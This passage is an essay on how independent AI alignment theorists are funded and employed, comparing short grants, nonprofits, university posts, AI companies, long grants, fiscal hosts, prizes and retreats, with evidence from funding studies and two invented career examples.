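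One reply came from someone who had already left. They had been below the threshold, wished they had given up earlier, and now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. They would have liked the field's guides to tell people like them not to try, though they weren't sure they would have believed it. They thought encouraging more people to enter would make more people suffer as they had.

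Another commenter pointed out that demanding professions reject people all the time. Medical schools turn away students with poor grades because bad doctors do harm, and bad alignment research can do harm too. The commenter argued that researchers should partly filter themselves, since most alignment research takes place outside institutions that would do it for them. Someone replied that they had never heard "you might not be smart enough" said so openly in any other community, even very selective ones, and that too many people responded by ruling themselves out.

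A third objection concerns how unequal researchers are. If nobody knows how to train good theorists, the field has to search for exceptional ones, which makes sense if an exceptional person is worth 1,000 ordinary ones but not if they are worth three. In a group of 100 with one exceptional member, that person would do about 91% of the work in the first case and 3% in the second. But the same figures can also support the post's author. If one person does 91% of the work, turning that person away by mistake is a disaster, so confident early judgements become more dangerous.

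Early judgements of a researcher's ability are sometimes wrong. One commenter had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when, in 2015, a senior member of the community told them they were probably not smart enough for alignment. The senior member admitted two years later to having been wrong, though the commenter added that they still hadn't done much impressive research. Another commenter had heard from researchers that it is hard to judge less than six months of output, and that one or two years is more realistic. The second commenter also said that Wentworth thinks people have about five years' worth of bad ideas to get through before they might have good ones. If that is roughly right, a funder who judges a newcomer four months into a first grant will learn very little.

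Nobody in the discussion had evidence about burnout itself, but one commenter described another possible cause. Some people, the commenter said, believe that the world will probably end and that they aren't good enough to prevent it. They can't take a day off without feeling that they have betrayed the future, or quit with a clear conscience. This would wear them out even if nobody ranked them. Another commenter worried more about people who do research out of a vague sense of obligation than about people who enjoy it but aren't yet good at it. rmoehn, who left to do what he found fun, seems closer to those who work from obligation.

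The ranking may also be partly local. A commenter in Germany hadn't noticed the habit and thought living there might be the reason. But independents can't escape it entirely by living elsewhere, because grant applications are ranked too. The LTFF's managers scored applications numerically, and in spring 2021 four of six gave Wentworth's grant the highest possible score. Employees go through something similar when they apply for a job and perhaps again for a promotion, but a theorist on six-month grants goes through it twice a year, and a low score can end their income.

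### When leaving is a good result

Some of the grantmakers hoped these recipients would stop being independent. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, Gleave wrote that he set a fairly high bar for independent research because he believed most people were more productive in a research organisation. He recommended $25,000 for the theorist working on debate partly so the results could demonstrate their ability to future employers or funders.

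Gleave applied the same reasoning to Shimi the following spring. Shimi had recently finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science and eventually wanted to work at an organisation, but the pandemic had made it hard to find a position. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him a year of funding to continue his research while he looked for one. Gleave was reassured that Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, was advising Shimi for about an hour a week. By 2022 Shimi was at Conjecture.

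The grant succeeded as a bridge to a job. It was also meant to fund an attempt to define goal-directedness formally, although Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition that everybody accepted. Evaluators who counted only careers would record a success whether or not Shimi finished that work, but they might record a failure if they counted only theorems.

Turnover may be a healthy form of sorting, because many people can't know whether they are suited to this research until they try it, and a short grant lets them find out cheaply. rmoehn decided that software suited him better, and the commenter who moved to practical machine learning was glad to have left. If both were right about themselves, longer grants would only have delayed a good decision.

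Attrition improves the field only if the people who stay are better researchers than those who leave, and there are reasons to doubt this. When the money runs out, people with savings or well-placed friends can continue longer. Strain drives out people who worry, who may also be the most likely to check their own proofs. Employers' offers go disproportionately to the strongest researchers, so they draw away the people whose independent research funders would most like to keep supporting.

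When a funder refuses a renewal or a grantee accepts a job, the funder could save some of the unfinished work by paying for one more month, on condition that the theorist writes up the failed definitions, the open questions and the reasons for abandoning each approach. At rmoehn's rate this would cost $5,000, much less than paying the next person to make the same mistakes.

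## Other ways to employ a theorist, and what each costs in freedom

Many people in alignment think that most researchers do worse work alone than in an organisation, whether a university lab, a nonprofit or a company. A commenter on LessWrong mentioned this belief in a discussion about funding individuals, and asked why it wasn't a strong reason to fund organisations instead. Another commenter disagreed, saying that most of the best work comes from independents and very small organisations. This commenter said that jobs at AI companies have led many alignment researchers into what is basically capabilities work, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful, and that academics often drift the same way or start chasing prestige.

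Neither commenter offered much evidence. The first reported a common belief without giving reasons for it. The second relied on impressions and one example, a promising researcher who had joined a lab and was now writing a document to persuade colleagues about which research mattered. The second also grouped Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center with the independents, when each had three or four people. Their staff had an employer, so these examples support small teams more than working alone.

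Both claims could be true. The second commenter conceded that many independents never make much progress, and that organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire. Suppose 100 independents produce five excellent pieces of work, but 65 of them produce nothing useful. Suppose also that 100 employees produce two excellent pieces, and only 20 of them produce nothing useful. The typical researcher then does better in an organisation, yet most of the excellent work comes from independents. A funder looking for rare successes might prefer the independents, while someone planning a career might prefer the job. Organisations also choose whom they hire, so their staff might have done better than independents wherever they worked.

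### Is independent research a "band-aid"?

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (21 September 2023), Marius Hobbhahn argued that the field has far too few employers and that independent research is only a "band-aid" for the problem. He had recently founded Apollo Research and warned readers that this biased him.

Apollo was hiring at the time, and Hobbhahn thought it had many more qualified applicants than it could employ. Training programmes were also rejecting people he believed could contribute. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places, depending on the standard, though he said he had no solid method. He argued that independent research couldn't absorb them, because almost nobody with a family or work experience would take the risk. He also said, anecdotally, that women were less willing than men to work this way. Some people at technology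 companies would leave for a safety organisation but not for a grant. He thought funders would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed, since many of their employees would otherwise contribute nothing.

His estimate of the gap draws partly on rejections at several organisations, and some people were rejected by more than one. If 100 people each apply to the same five organisations and each organisation hires four of them, there are 20 hires and 480 rejections. That is 24 rejections for every place, but only 80 people are left without a job, or four for every place.

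Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for the first year, including equipment and office space. A group of five would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, the same as 12 to 36 average LTFF grants.

Money may not be the main obstacle, though. A researcher at FAR AI, another alignment nonprofit, argued that the field lacks senior people. Courses and short programmes are available, but few people have the experience and the agenda to found an organisation that could employ newcomers. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to lead by leading, and that many fairly junior researchers would already make good mentors. The most capable mentors tend to be at large laboratories, where they have little reason to take on beginners.

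Developments since then support the FAR AI researcher's view, at least for organisations. Part of Resolution's grant depends on its growth, and the Transformative AI Fund expects more donations than existing organisations can spend. A theorist waiting for a grant renewal could fairly reply that little of this money has reached individuals.

The FAR AI researcher was also sceptical of juniors working alone, and couldn't think of another field where they do so without supervision. Someone replied that Einstein had his miracle year in such a setting. But Einstein had a salary from the Swiss patent office in 1905, so his case is better evidence for steady pay with no one setting the research agenda than for short grants.

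Hobbhahn's plan is particularly weak when applied to theory. He thought a new organisation could do without a great agenda and spend its first year or so replicating or extending other people's work. A critic asked where this left people who wanted to spend that time understanding the problem and forming new approaches. Replication teaches useful skills and may catch an error in an experimental field, but in agent foundations, five more people extending the same few frameworks would mostly add to the crowding that Refine had tried to relieve.

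A theorist who already has an agenda can start a small nonprofit, which offers regular pay and colleagues who discuss the work every day. The founder keeps control of the research but has less time for it. If the founder of a group of three spends half the week on payroll, hiring and fundraising, the arrangement is worthwhile only if the other two can advance the agenda. Those two receive a salary but give up choosing their own problems. The group usually depends on the same funders as independents do, and if a grant isn't renewed, three people lose their pay.

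### University posts

A permanent university post solves the pay problem better than a small nonprofit can. It also brings students, seminars and colleagues who may recognise a theorem from their own subject. Some people in alignment worry that public funding would go to the wrong work because politicians don't understand the problem. One commenter answered that universities already support many kinds of specialised, long-term research that politicians don't understand.

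Permanent posts are scarce, however, and the years before one are the least free. A junior academic has to teach and to publish where hiring committees will notice, and agent foundations still has few such venues. A doctoral student also needs a supervisor who will accept the topic. The FAR AI researcher pointed out that even a mediocre doctorate earns a title, while two years of independent research with little to show for them may look bad on a CV.

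A university's own money may give beginners more freedom than a competitive grant would. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a 2018 study of Japanese scientists, which found that work funded by competitive grants was more novel on average than work funded by internal block funding. The advantage held only for high-status scientists, and for low-status scientists competitive funding went with less novelty. A 2021 study of a Swiss funding programme found that scientists with a record of novel work got lower ratings and fewer awards. Perhaps unknown researchers write safer proposals because they expect novelty to count against them. Both studies looked at established sciences, but an unknown alignment theorist applying to a fund has much the same reason to be cautious.

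### AI companies

AI companies pay the most and offer colleagues who know how current systems behave. In the early 2010s, according to Transformer, organisations such as DeepMind gave people freedom to work on alignment and offered more resources, research time and prestige than universities could.

The current worry is that the employer's interests gradually change the research. *What just happened?* argues that the alignment community failed to stop the boundary between alignment and capabilities research from eroding. It says this happened partly because almost any project can be defended as helping alignment more than capabilities, or as buying time for later alignment work, and partly because people were extremely afraid of publicly criticising the powerful. Another writer estimated that more than half of the field's talent works at the leading companies, and feared that those companies'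 incentives therefore shape the field's view of how well things are going.

Some critics suspect that people believe ordinary deep learning will solve alignment because the belief lets them take well-paid, high-status jobs without guilt. But people's motives for a belief can't settle whether it is true, and people who enjoy mathematics also have a motive to believe that alignment needs more of it.

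A pure theorist may be less likely than an experimenter to improve products by accident, since a theorem about trust between an AI system and its successor doesn't obviously help to sell anything. But that also gives a company little reason to pay for the work, so a manager is more likely to move the theorist to something more urgent. The company may also restrict what its staff publish, which would make it harder for outsiders to check their results. In return, the theorist can reach people who build advanced systems. For example, evhub's essay first went to colleagues at Anthropic, whom an independent researcher would have had trouble reaching.

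### Paying people for longer

A researcher living on grants once complained that initial funding was quite easy to get, but that nobody had a plan for what came after the first year or two, except a job at a large lab. The researcher argued that paying for projects made this worse, because it assumes that someone can leave their usual work for a year, finish a project and go back. A theorist may need a year of study before doing useful work, and by the end of the project may be unable to return to an earlier career.

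A funder can instead choose a person and let them decide what to work on. The economist Tyler Cowen runs his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, roughly this way because he thinks a good applicant will often judge what matters better than he can. Researchers don't always expect to follow their project plans anyway. In a discussion under *leogao's Shortform*, one researcher said that grant proposals often felt "very fake" because they described the current best idea, which the researcher didn't expect to work out as written.

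Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* that funders who fund people rather than projects, and pick them by the usual signs of achievement, may reinforce advantages those people already have. Project grants let reviewers assess a definite plan, but may favour small advances over bold ones.

#### The Howard Hughes study

The best-known evidence for long, flexible funding comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, with others funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. HHMI tolerated early failure and funded scientists for five years at a time, reducing support gradually if it didn't renew them. NIH grants had shorter terms, paid for a specified project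 and were hard to renew after a failure.

The HHMI group was 73 life scientists who received its support in 1993, 1994 or 1995. Azoulay and colleagues tracked their work through 2006, according to an account of the working paper in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). HHMI had picked people who were already outstanding, so the researchers compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before HHMI's support, then compared how each group's output changed.

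HHMI support led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. These figures imply that each paper was about 41% more likely to reach the top 1% (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41). The HHMI scientists were also more likely to change the direction of their research.

They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) treats the increase in both hits and failures as evidence of a riskier strategy. The hits are the stronger evidence, because failures rose by about as much as total output and the share of papers that failed hardly changed.

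HHMI's scientists had longer funding, more money and more freedom all at once, so the study can't show which of these mattered. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* cites it as evidence about both long-term incentives and larger budgets. HHMI's selectors may also have spotted promise that didn't yet show in scientists' publications, in which case some of those they chose would have done better anyway.

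Unlike an independent theorist, the biologists also had laboratory colleagues and journals with referees. Researchers could judge the biologists' success by citations because biology produces enough papers for the top 1% most cited to be a meaningful group. A fund that gave an alignment theorist five years would still have to decide at the end whether the work was good, though it would have much more evidence than it has after four months.

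#### Newcomers and long grants

Other research suggests that grants change what newcomers do more than they change what established researchers do. *The geography of novel and atypical research* reports on Veugelers and colleagues' 2022 study of the European Research Council, which funds researchers across Europe. Early-career scientists who won a grant were more likely to take up risky research than those who applied and failed, but the study found no such effect for advanced researchers. It also found that the selection process penalised risky proposals, so the young scientists who might have used the freedom best may have had trouble getting it.

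A lottery is one way to reduce this problem. From 2013 to 2021 the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, had a jury choose some proposals from a vetted pool and chose others by lottery. Parr and colleagues report that this brought in more early-career researchers and more women, and that the projects chosen by lottery did as well as the jury's on measures such as publications and patent applications. Those measures mean less in agent foundations. Still, if evaluators can reject hopeless applications but can't rank the rest, a lottery would keep good newcomers from losing to people the evaluators happen to know.

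A five-year grant at $60,000 a year costs $300,000, the same as ten six-month grants, but the funder gives up nine chances to stop. HHMI's gradual reduction suggests a compromise, in which a fund reviews a theorist after three years and, if it decides not to continue, pays a final $30,000 for another six months. The theorist would have time to write up unfinished work and look for a job, and would know the date of the next decision years in advance.

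Long grants take away almost no freedom and remove much of the strain of renewing funding. But they don't provide a colleague or a referee, and a theorist with a five-year grant and nobody to talk to can spend all five years working on the wrong definition.

### Legal hosts, prizes and retreats

In fiscal sponsorship, a charity acts as the theorist's legal host and handles the paperwork. In the fuller version, the charity hires the theorist, runs the payroll and deducts tax. The theorist has an employer on paper but still chooses the research, and so counts as independent here. In a lighter version, the charity passes the money on as a grant and the theorist handles the tax. In 2023 Hobbhahn named Rethink Priorities as one possible host for a new organisation.

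Hosts usually charge a percentage of the grant. An 8% fee on a $60,000 grant would be $4,800. The host's duty to fund only charitable work could also rule out a commercial product, so Wentworth and Lorell, who hoped to sell a product based on their theory, might have needed a separate company. A host can also refuse, as MIRI's theorists found in 2024.

Prizes pay for finished work, so a researcher needs no plan or permission, and nobody can cut off the money halfway. But researchers have to support themselves until they win. Someone who needs $120,000 for two years of work and has a 10% chance of winning a $200,000 prize would get $20,000 on average, and will most likely get nothing. Prizes therefore favour people with savings or another job. Parr and colleagues point out that a prize's influence depends on what it rewards, and that prizes can strengthen existing networks of prestige.

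Prizes work best when everyone can recognise a winning answer. Agent foundations has few problems of that kind, and AI systems are now good at solving them. A prize for a definition that other researchers had found useful for three years would suit theorists better, since the judges could rely on more than their first impression, but it would pay out at least three years after the work was done.

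#### A month at AFFINE

Some independents mainly need company, and they can get it without taking a job. In 2026 thirty people spent a month at AFFINE, a residential seminar on the hardest conceptual problems in alignment. Demski, Kosoy and Hänni were among the mentors. Because good mentors are scarce, the organisers relied mostly on participants teaching one another. Participants used an app to list topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them.

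The organisers wanted nobody to worry about output, but at first participants assumed the organisers were secretly judging them on something and tried to work out what it was. Eventually the organisers told them outright that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything on which they could make significant headway in a month. After that, people filled whiteboards instead of writing papers. Thirty people with no renewal at stake found it hard to stop performing, and theorists on six-month grants probably find it harder.

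A month later, participants gave AFFINE 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their long-term productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1. These scores are high, but they come from people who had chosen to spend a month on alignment theory and had recently returned from it. There was no comparison group, and the organisers wrote that the numbers don't matter.

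On average, participants were still in touch with 7.3 others and would have considered asking more than ten for a small favour, such as reviewing a post. A newcomer who gets careful comments from even two of them has solved much of the feedback problem. These contacts may fade within a year, and a month away is difficult for anyone with small children or an ordinary job. AFFINE's organisers plan another seminar, perhaps before the end of 2026, and a fellowship for longer work.

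### The alternatives side by side

A job usually takes up a theorist's whole week, but a theorist can combine a long grant with a legal host and a yearly retreat. The table shows what is typical of each arrangement, and particular employers and funders will differ.

| Arrangement | What it repairs | What it leaves open | What it costs in freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nonprofit | Pay, feedback | Outside checking; the organisation's own renewals | Staff follow the founder's agenda; the founder loses research time |
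| University post | Pay, feedback, checking | Measures of progress | Teaching, and pressure to publish in recognised venues |
| AI company | Pay, feedback | Outside checking | The employer chooses the problem and may limit publication |
| Multi-year grant to a person | Pay, strain | Feedback, checking | Almost nothing |
| Legal host | Payroll and tax | Finding the money; everything about the research itself | A fee, and a duty to do charitable work |
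| Prize | Reward for progress, if judges can recognise it | Living costs during the work | A pull towards what judges like |
| Retreat | Feedback, some of the strain | Pay, checking | A few weeks |

None of these arrangements gives theorists an agreed measure of progress. Companies and universities have their own measures, such as usefulness to a product or papers in good journals, and theorists who work there will feel some pressure to meet them.

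### Two invented theorists

Suppose Ines has published on trust between AI systems for six years. Other researchers use one of her theorems, she has a regular coauthor, and she thinks her main open problem will take three more years. A nonprofit offers her $150,000 a year. A funder offers $90,000 a year for three years, paid through a host that keeps 8%, which leaves her $82,800 a year.

The nonprofit promises that she can keep her research agenda, but its leaders may change their minds, as MIRI's did. If she puts the chance of this at 10% a year, she has a 73% chance (0.9³) of three uninterrupted years on her problem. The grant makes those years nearly certain, but she gives up about $200,000 in salary over the period and the company of colleagues. If finishing the problem matters most to her, she should take the grant and use some of it to pay two people to check her proofs.

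If the funder offered only six-month grants, she should take the nonprofit job instead. Even with a 95% chance of each renewal, she would have only a 77% chance of getting through three years without a gap. That is barely better than her chance at the nonprofit, which pays much more and gives her people to talk to.

Tomas has a mathematics degree, some thoughtful notes that nobody has read, and no contacts in the field. *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* describes his position well. Universities have many problems, existing organisations are small and selective, and anyone good enough to get a grant has already spent a long time studying. Even if he got a first six-month grant, he would probably face a funding gap within three years.

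Freedom is worth much less to Tomas than to Ines because he doesn't yet have an agenda to protect. He would gain more from someone who read his work every week and told him what he still needed to learn, as rmoehn wished someone had done for him in 2016. An apprenticeship like Duleba's or a junior post at a small nonprofit would provide that, even if he didn't choose the problem he worked on. A month at something like AFFINE might help him find a problem of his own.

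A doctorate would give the theorist steadier pay and a supervisor, but if he started in 2027 he might not finish until 2032. If he expects advanced AI before then, he should probably choose a doctorate only if he would be glad of the degree even after leaving alignment. If every supervised place turned him down, a single six-month grant would still be worth trying, provided an experienced researcher agreed beforehand to a weekly call. Independence should matter more to him once he has a problem of his own that his mentor doesn't want to work on.
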